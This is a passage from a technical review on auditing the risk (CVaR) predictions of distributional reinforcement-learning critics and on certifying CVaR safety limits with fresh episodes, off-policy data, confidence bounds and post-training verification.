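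The second averaged the quantiles predicted by five critics that learned from shared data. Compared with using one of these critics alone, averaging reduced the refutation rate from 95% to 81% in Breakout, 100% to 98% in Seaquest and 95% to 57% in Asterix. The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout. The correlation with the simulated gaps was still at most 0.14, although averaging should help when the critics make different errors.

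The third repair was to recalibrate the predictions. Prasad fitted a rising curve from predicted to simulated gaps on some states and applied it to others. On the control task, simulation refuted none of the corrected predictions, and they kept 98% to 99% of the real trade-offs. On MinAtar, the correction shrank the top predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size, and they no longer indicated any real trade-off. Prasad concludes that the critics' predictions contain no usable information about the true risk. That may be right, but the experiment does not distinguish an uninformative critic from a game with almost no trade-offs, where predicting almost none is correct.

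In a separate test, Prasad trained the same architecture directly on the simulated return distributions, and it could fit them. This suggests that the size of the network is not the problem.

### Two errors that spoiled earlier audits

A mistake led Prasad's first audit to conclude that all the predicted risk was false. Copying a game in memory also copied its random number generator, so every run from a saved state had the same random events and the same return. The program gave no error message, and Prasad noticed only because a game in which objects should appear at random was behaving predictably. The later audits gave each restarted copy a new random seed. The control task offers some protection against this mistake, because cloned generators would have made its gambles look riskless too.

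The second audit had the opposite problem and confirmed trade-offs that did not exist. Two finite samples of returns will differ slightly even if the two actions have identical return distributions, so the simulated gap is above zero. In one Breakout state, pairs of 200-return samples from the same distribution had an average gap of 0.07, and 5% of pairs had a gap above about 0.22. Prasad had counted any gap above 0.05 as real, and so counted two-thirds of the predictions as confirmed.

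This noise floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so 2,000 runs reduce it from 0.22 to about 0.07. Checking CVaR requires even more runs, because only 20 of the 2,000 are in the tail at α = 0.01.

### Checks on the absolute level of risk

The excess gap compares two actions, so an error that shifts both predictions by the same amount cancels out. Ignoring such errors is reasonable when choosing between actions, but a limit on the CVaR of cost depends on the absolute level of the prediction. Prasad's critic networks also predicted returns for a few discrete actions, whereas many safe-driving and robotics agents use critics that predict cost for continuous actions.

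Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested absolute predictions on four simulated robots with continuous actions. After a million training steps, they froze each policy and compared its critic's predictions with returns from repeated runs. For an IQN critic, the results were:

| Task | Predicted spread divided by actual spread | Returns inside the critic's 80% interval | Same, after aligning the means |
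|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 | 5% | 97% |
| Walker2d | 4.9 | 46% | 100% |
| Hopper | 11.2 | 24% | 100% |
| Ant | 1.2 | 27% | 85% |

The intervals were too wide, but they still missed most of the returns because they were centered too low. The paper attributes the low means to training targets that use the lower of two critics' predictions, a common precaution against overestimating returns. For returns, a low mean and an exaggerated spread both make the predicted CVaR too pessimistic. For costs, a low mean would reduce the predicted CVaR while an exaggerated spread would increase it, so the prediction could understate the risk.

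The excessive spread agrees with Prasad's finding that critics predict risk that is not there. But rare events can also make critics miss risk that does exist. Haußmann and Kandemir built a task in which a risky action leads to a catastrophe with probability 0.005. Critics that represent the return by 128 equally likely values misjudged this probability by a factor of at least 120. The same resolution limit affects quantile critics with fixed levels.

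Their own critic learns a continuous distribution and draws 100,000 samples from it, which brought the estimated probability of a catastrophe to within about 20% of the true value. It estimated the severity less accurately, which left a large error in its CVaR. At α = 0.001, that error was 6.9, compared with 0.30 for a critic with 2,048 equally likely values.

### Offline critics under a fixed policy

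In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) checked critics that learn from a fixed dataset. They point out that some earlier evaluations trained each critic alongside its own changing policy but compared its predictions with the returns of a different policy, so a mismatch could come from the policies rather than the critic. To avoid this, they froze one policy, trained every critic to predict that policy's returns, and simulated it from 1,578 state-action pairs in a robot manipulation task.

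C51 was the most accurate, with a typical Wasserstein distance of 12.2 from the simulated returns, compared with 16.7 for IQN and 54.2 for Value Flows, which builds a distribution by gradually transforming random numbers. These distances cover the whole distribution, so they don't show which critic has the most accurate tail. Value Flows still performed well in the researchers' tests of agent performance, which again shows that good performance is weak evidence of accurate predictions.

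In a small machine-replacement task, IQN and C51 both led to the best policy for CVaR at α = 0.1. This seems to conflict with Prasad's results, but training here could use fresh targets for each state instead of single stored transitions. Together with the RiskyGrid control, the result suggests that these critics can represent risk correctly when the risk is clear in the training data.

Some critics can underestimate risk when they learn from stored transitions. Groom and colleagues' FlowIQN sorts the target returns for each transition and fits them with a squared error. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state that returns 0 or a state that returns 10. Each stored transition contains only one of these states, so its targets are either all 0 or all 10. FlowIQN then learns the average, 5, at every quantile level, and predicts a CVaR of 5 at α = 0.1 when the true value is 0.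 Groom and colleagues acknowledge that FlowIQN underestimates the spread in this way. Their fixed-policy test could not reveal the problem because the benchmark's transitions are deterministic.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction corrects a model's intervals using its errors on held-out data. If 90% of held-out outcomes fall within 12 points of the predicted mean, an interval of plus or minus 12 should contain about 90% of new outcomes of the same kind. In *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024) calibrate a quantile critic during training because quantile regression alone does not guarantee coverage. They warn that the conformal guarantee may fail in reinforcement learning, where samples depend on one another and their distribution can shift.

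In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to tasks with no fixed end, where nobody observes the full return. For each held-out state, they add up the next k rewards and complete the return with a random draw from the critic's distribution at the state reached. They then measure how far this total is from the predicted mean. They also resample the held-out data to match the states and actions that the policy under test would produce.

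In two small tasks with γ = 0.8, the critic's 90% intervals contained the return less than 90% of the time, which agrees with the raw coverage Haußmann and Kandemir found. The conformal intervals contained the return close to 90% of the time, including when a different policy had collected the data.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker. Coverage can fall short of 90% by the error in the resampling weights plus

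√(2Lγᵏ W)

where L is the highest probability density of the return and W is the expected value of the critic's largest W1 error at any state. With L = 0.1, W = 1 and k = 5, this term is 0.26 at γ = 0.8 and 0.44 at γ = 0.99. The guaranteed coverage is then at most 64% or 46%. A larger k reduces the term, but the weights become harder to estimate when the policies differ. The bound also requires a continuous return, so it does not cover tasks with only fixed rewards.

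These intervals do not solve the problem Prasad's audit found. In the version Gan and colleagues tested, the calibration gives every state the same margin, so the margin cannot show where the risk is higher. Coverage is also averaged over states, so a rate of 90% could mean that the interval always contains the return in nine-tenths of states and never in the rest. Coverage does not determine CVaR either because, like VaR, it does not measure how far beyond the limit a bad return falls.

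## From an estimate to a safety guarantee

The audits found that critics' risk predictions often did not match simulated outcomes, so a policy can meet a CVaR limit according to its critic and still violate it. Guaranteeing that a policy meets the limit therefore requires evidence that does not depend on the critic.

### What a true CVaR limit implies

If a policy's true CVaR_α(C) is at most d, the average cost over its worst fraction α of episodes is at most d. Since VaR never exceeds CVaR, at most a fraction α of all episodes have a cost above d.

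If costs are never negative, the limit also means that the probability of a cost of x or more, for any x above d, is at most αd/x. If such costs were more frequent, they alone would push the tail average above d. With d = 25 and α = 0.05, a cost of 1,000 or more can occur in up to one episode in 800. That may be acceptable for a single robot, but a fleet that makes 800 trips a day could average one such accident a day.

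*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) proves that, when constraint values have a known lower bound, a policy whose CVaR is below the limit by a margin exceeds the limit less often. For example, if costs are nonnegative and the limit is 25, a CVaR of 20 at α = 0.05 means that at most 4% of episodes exceed the limit.

The CVaR limit applies to all episodes together, not to each starting state. If 1% of episodes begin in a state that always leads to a cost of 100, and the rest have zero cost, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is only 20.

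### Allowing for critic error

If a critic's quantile estimates have a root-mean-square error of δ, its CVaR estimate can be off by up to δ/√α. With δ = 5 and α = 0.05, that error can reach about 22.4, so keeping the true CVaR below a limit of 25 is guaranteed only if the estimated CVaR is at most 2.6. If the policy were instead trained to an estimated CVaR of 25, the true CVaR could be about 47. With δ above 5.6, the error could exceed 25, and no positive target would be low enough.

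The guarantee is still much stronger than one based on the mean. Keswani and colleagues show that if the critic's mean cost is at most d, the true CVaR can be as high as (d + δ)/α, which is 600 here.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows δ in practice. Measuring it on typical actions does not solve this, because a trained policy tends to select actions whose cost the critic underestimates. A critic may be accurate for 99% of the actions in its data and badly wrong for the other 1%, and the trained policy may select those actions most often. Further training also changes the policy, so an earlier measurement of δ may no longer apply.

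### A certificate from fresh episodes

Running the finished policy avoids the critic altogether. The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula makes this simple, because y + E[(C − y)⁺]/α is at least as large as the true CVaR for every y:

1. Freeze the policy.
2. Choose y from a separate set of episodes, for example their VaR.
3. Run n fresh episodes and average (C − y)⁺.
4. Add a margin for sampling error, divide by α and add y.

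If costs lie between 0 and B, then (C − y)⁺ lies between 0 and B − y. Hoeffding's inequality, which Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, describe as a standard way to bound a mean loss, supplies the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ now stands for the allowed chance of error,

CVaR_α(C) ≤ y + (average of (C − y)⁺)/α + ((B − y)/α) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The tail fraction α describes how the policy behaves, while δ is the probability that the test episodes went well enough by chance to make the guarantee wrong. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) makes the same distinction for learned safety certificates, with one parameter for the violation rate and another for the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

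With costs between 0 and 100, y = 0 and 95% confidence, reducing the last term to 5 takes about 60,000 episodes at α = 0.1 and 6 million at α = 0.01. The number of episodes grows as 1/α² because the margin is divided by α.

With y = 0, the bound is the mean cost divided by α, plus the margin. This works well if most episodes cost nothing, but fails if every episode has some routine cost. Suppose α = 0.1 and a policy costs 60 in 5% of episodes and 10 in the rest. Its true CVaR is 35, but its mean cost is 12.5, so the bound is at least 125, which is more than the maximum cost. Choosing y = 10 lowers the bound to 35 plus the margin.

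A tighter inequality saves far more episodes. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that the range permits, but here (C − y)⁺ is zero in most episodes. A sharper version divides the average of (C − y)⁺ by its range B − y to get a number p, and takes as the upper bound the largest q for which

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

The table assumes that the observed average equals its expected value:

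| Method | Bound with unlimited data, α = 0.1 | Episodes for a margin of 5 | Bound with unlimited data, α = 0.01 | Episodes for a margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0, Hoeffding | 125 | 60,000 | 1,025 | 6.0 million |
| y = 10, Hoeffding | 35 | 49,000 | 35 | 4.9 million |
| y = 10, sharper version | 35 | 5,900 | 35 | 61,000 |

With the sharper version, the number of episodes grows roughly as 1/α.

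Every method needs a minimum number of episodes to certify a CVaR bound. A policy that costs 100 with probability 0.0025 and 0 otherwise has a CVaR of exactly 25 at α = 0.01, and it has more than a 5% chance of completing 1,100 episodes without an accident. Certifying with 95% confidence that the CVaR is at most 25 therefore takes about 1,200 episodes, even if all of them are harmless. One hundred harmless episodes, a common test size in the benchmark comparisons, show with the same confidence only that the CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most 59.

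Snell and colleagues avoid choosing y by using the sorted test costs to bound the whole cost distribution, which gives a CVaR bound at every α at once. Their version for CVaR concentrates its statistical power on the upper tail, but it can still be very conservative. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a new method on three image and text tasks with losses between 0 and 1. With 200 calibration examples, the method of Snell and colleagues left the CVaR 0.32 to 0.34 away from its target on average. The new method, which works out how a batch of future losses could fall between the observed ones, reduced the gap to between 0.08 and 0.14.

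A third method, based on a large-sample approximation, held in only about 84% of trials, which Shi and colleagues count as a failure of control. Their own guarantee requires that no loss rises as the designer increases a single setting. A classification threshold can meet this requirement, but slowing a robot down may raise its loss in some episodes.

All these certificates need a maximum cost. The bounds of Prashanth and colleagues do not, but they contain constants that depend on the unknown cost distribution, so nobody can calculate a certificate from the test episodes alone.

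### Spending simulator time where the tail is uncertain

Running complete episodes wastes many of the samples if the agent rarely reaches the dangerous states. Some simulators can restart from any state, and *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate the CVaR of a fixed policy. The method first samples every state-action pair a few times, calculates how much the uncertainty at each pair affects the CVaR estimate, and then samples the influential pairs more often.

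In the paper's example, the agent visits two state-action pairs equally often, and their rewards have the same mean and variance. Only one pair can lead to a return in the tail, and the method gives that pair 90% of the new samples. On small benchmarks, the method needed between a quarter and half as many simulator steps as sampling complete episodes to reach the same accuracy.

This improves the estimate but does not guarantee its accuracy. The theory describes the error as the number of samples becomes very large. A short first round may miss a rare outcome, and the method may then assign too few samples to the pair that produces it. Bourigault and colleagues make this less likely by also giving samples to frequently visited pairs, but that doesn't help if the dangerous pair is rarely visited.

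### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers usually save many versions of a policy during training and deploy the one that tests best. That version's test result is partly luck, so the certificate has to account for the selection. Snell and colleagues do this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 50 checkpoints, ln(1/δ) rises from 3.0 to 6.9, and keeping the same margin requires 2.3 times as many episodes.

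Image classifiers can all use the same test images, but each reinforcement learning policy produces its own episodes. Certifying all 50 candidates at α = 0.1 and y = 0 therefore raises the total from 60,000 episodes to about 6.9 million. Choosing one checkpoint with a small test and certifying only that one on fresh episodes takes 110,000, with 1,000 for each checkpoint and 60,000 for the chosen one. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) takes the same approach to limits on the probability of a violation, fixing a candidate policy on one dataset and validating it on new trajectories.

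The saving disappears if the developer keeps trying new checkpoints until one passes. If 50 unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 92%. The developer has to divide the allowed error among all the attempts, including the failed ones.

Even with one attempt per policy, 95% confidence does not mean that 95% of certified policies are safe. Suppose developers test 1,000 policies, of which 10 are safe and always pass, and the 990 unsafe ones each have a 5% chance of passing. About 60 policies pass, and about 50 of them are unsafe. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) gives the same warning about its own certificate when certification is rare.

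### Guarantees about training and about the final policy

Trust-region methods bound how far a policy can exceed a limit after a single update, but *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* states that none of its updates guarantees that the new policy meets the limit. Such results concern accidents during training, whereas a certificate from fresh episodes covers only the frozen policy, which may have crashed thousands of times while learning. If the policy keeps learning after deployment, the first update invalidates the certificate.

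The example policy has an accident with a cost of 60 in 0.5% of episodes, so 61,000 test episodes at α = 0.01 would include about 300 accidents. This is a strong reason to certify the policy in a simulator, although the result then depends on how well the simulator matches reality.

A guarantee can also cover the training procedure instead of a single policy. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) calculates CVaR over the randomness in both the training data and the resulting policy's outcomes. Suppose 90% of training runs produce a policy that never incurs a cost, and 10% produce one that always incurs a cost of 50. Most of the policies have a CVaR of 0, but the procedure has a CVaR of 50 at α = 0.05. Someone who deploys one tested policy needs that policy's CVaR, while someone who will retrain every month without a full test needs the procedure's CVaR.

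Haroon and Fleming certify the training data. Their method ranks recorded episodes by a learned safety score and checks which of 200 randomly chosen episodes exceeded the cost budget. It then selects a set in which, with 90% confidence, at most 25% of episodes are over budget, and trains a policy to imitate them. It issued a certificate for four of fifteen benchmark tasks and issued no certificate for the other eleven. On the four tasks with certificates, the policies had mean costs between 1 and 9, against budgets of 20 or 25. Haroon and Fleming report the policy's cost but do not bound it. An imitator can make mistakes that no recorded episode contains, so certifying the data does not replace testing the policy.

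### Evaluating CVaR from another policy's data

When test episodes are expensive or dangerous, a designer may want to estimate a new policy's CVaR from episodes that an older policy produced. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, weight each recorded episode by how much more likely the new policy was to take the same actions:

ρ = product over steps of π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

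To estimate the probability that the new policy's cost is at most x, Chandak and colleagues add up ρ over the recorded episodes whose cost is at most x and divide by the total number of episodes. Doing this for every x gives the cost distribution, from which they compute the CVaR. They also derive confidence bounds that hold for a finite number of episodes. Their bootstrap bounds are much narrower but do not guarantee the stated coverage.

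The method requires the old policy's action probabilities, and the old policy must have some chance of taking any action that the new one might take. The weights also become extremely uneven in long episodes. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one takes the first with probability 0.6. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and the mean squared weight after T steps is 1.04^T. This is about 50 after 100 steps, so 10,000 recorded episodes of that length are roughly as informative as 200 from the new policy, and at 400 steps they are less informative than one.

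A deterministic new policy is even harder to evaluate. If the old policy chose between two actions at random at each step, the new policy would match all its actions in only about one 20-step episode in a million, and every other episode would have a weight of zero. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* that no estimator can improve on the error rate of importance weighting in the worst case. Their doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a learned model of the environment, which reduces the noise considerably when the model is accurate.

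Small errors in the estimated distribution can cause large errors in CVaR. Huang and colleagues bound the CVaR error by the largest error in any cumulative probability, multiplied by the range of outcomes and divided by α. If costs range from 0 to 100 and α = 0.05, an error of one percentage point in the cumulative probabilities can change the CVaR by as much as 20.

Actions missing from the recorded data are more dangerous than noise because the estimate gives no sign that they are missing. If the old policy never overtook on a bend, the records contain no crashes from doing so, and reweighting cannot add them. The old policy must therefore have sometimes taken the actions that the new policy might take. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) identifies this requirement, called overlap, as a central obstacle to learning risk-averse policies from recorded data.

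### When conditions change after deployment

CVaR is also the highest mean cost that can result when each outcome becomes at most 1/α times as likely. A certified CVaR limit of d at α = 0.05 therefore guarantees that the mean cost stays within d even if every costly outcome becomes up to 20 times as likely, but the CVaR under those new probabilities may exceed d.

For a CVaR limit to hold when conditions change, the designer has to certify it over a smaller tail. If no outcome becomes more than k times as likely, the new CVaR at α is at most the old CVaR at α/k. A designer who wants a limit at α = 0.05 to hold after a fivefold increase in accidents should certify it at α = 0.01.

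The factor applies to whole episodes, and changes at individual steps can compound. If an accident requires three independent mishaps and each becomes twice as likely, the accident becomes eight times as likely.

Reweighting never covers outcomes that had zero probability in testing. Chandak and colleagues cover some of these by assuming that no cumulative probability changes by more than ε. Under this assumption, a share ε of episodes can move to the maximum cost, even if that cost never occurred before. With ε = 0.01, costs up to 100 and α = 0.05, the CVaR bound rises by up to 20. If ε is as large as α, the bound becomes the maximum cost. The designer has to justify the choice of ε from knowledge of the new conditions, because it can't be determined from data collected under the original ones.

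### Verifying the network after training

Formal verification can check every input within a stated range, including inputs that never occurred in testing. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to VIA, an agent trained with a CVaR limit of 10 at α = 0.1. The robot had to cross a simulated 10-metre arena with eight obstacles.

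For each state the trained robot visited, a safety check calculated guaranteed bounds on the actions the robot could choose if its observations were slightly wrong. It then simulated nine actions within those bounds for one control step each. The state passed if none led to a collision. The check took about 2.5 seconds per state and required a very small network.

| Agent | Collisions | Mean cost | States that passed |
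|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no constraint | 15.0% | Not reported | 98.4% |
| RCPO, limit on mean cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| CVaR-CPO | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
| VIA on a real robot | 8.0% | Not reported | 99.2% |

VIA had the fewest collisions in simulation, but RCPO had the lowest mean cost, so selecting an agent by mean cost alone would have led to more collisions. Pass rate can also be misleading about safety. The unconstrained agent had a higher pass rate than RCPO but almost four times as many collisions. Over 500 trials on a real robot, VIA's collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, while its pass rate hardly changed.

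The pass rate is calculated over states, and most states are safe even in an episode that ends in a collision. On the real robot, 91% of the states in collision episodes passed. A one-step check also cannot detect a state from which a collision two steps later is unavoidable. He et al. acknowledge that only the action bounds are formally guaranteed and that the collision check is a sampled test. They attribute the lower success rate on the real robot partly to sensor noise and delays in carrying out actions.

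The experiment also does not show that VIA met its CVaR limit, because the paper reports only mean costs. He and colleagues adjust the penalty using observed costs, which they consider a more reliable constraint signal than their cost critic. But the penalty rises only when the estimated VaR plus the mean cost exceeds the limit, and this sum can be far below the CVaR. If 5% of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, the VaR at α = 0.1 is 0 and the mean is 5, so the sum is within the limit of 10 even though the CVaR is 50.

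*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combines a longer check with statistics. It verifies that a vehicle stays in its lane for a set number of steps from each of 2,000 sampled starting states, then bounds the probability of safety over the whole starting region. If all 2,000 pass, at most 0.15% of starting states fail, with 95% confidence. The guarantee does not extend beyond the chosen number of steps.

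### What to report with a CVaR result

Whether a controller can be certified as safe can depend on how a safe episode is defined. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) tested three trained controllers on a navigation task with 256 random seeds fixed in advance. An episode succeeded if the robot incurred no cost before reaching its first goal or completing 500 steps, so a robot that avoided all costs but never reached the goal also succeeded. The paper discloses that only 59 to 107 trajectories in each arm reached the goal before incurring a cost. It also discloses that an earlier version, which required the robot to reach the goal, could not certify a success probability of even 50%.

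For a CVaR result, readers need:

- the cost, its possible range, whether it is discounted, and how timeouts count
- the tail fraction α as a share of worst episodes, and the limit, both fixed before the test
- the CVaR of whole episodes with an upper confidence bound, the number of episodes, and how many of them had a serious cost
- how the developers chose the policy, from how many candidates, and whether the test episodes were fresh
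- the result of every training run, including those that broke the limit
- where the episodes came from, and how deployment may differ
- accidents during training, reported separately

A short statement for the example policy could read: "We chose one of 50 checkpoints using separate data, froze it, and ran 61,000 fresh simulated episodes. Undiscounted collision cost lies between 0 and 100 per episode. The average cost over the worst 1% of episodes was 35, and the true value is at most 40 with 95% confidence. The serious accidents, each with a cost of 60, occurred in 305 episodes. We have not tested the policy on a real robot."
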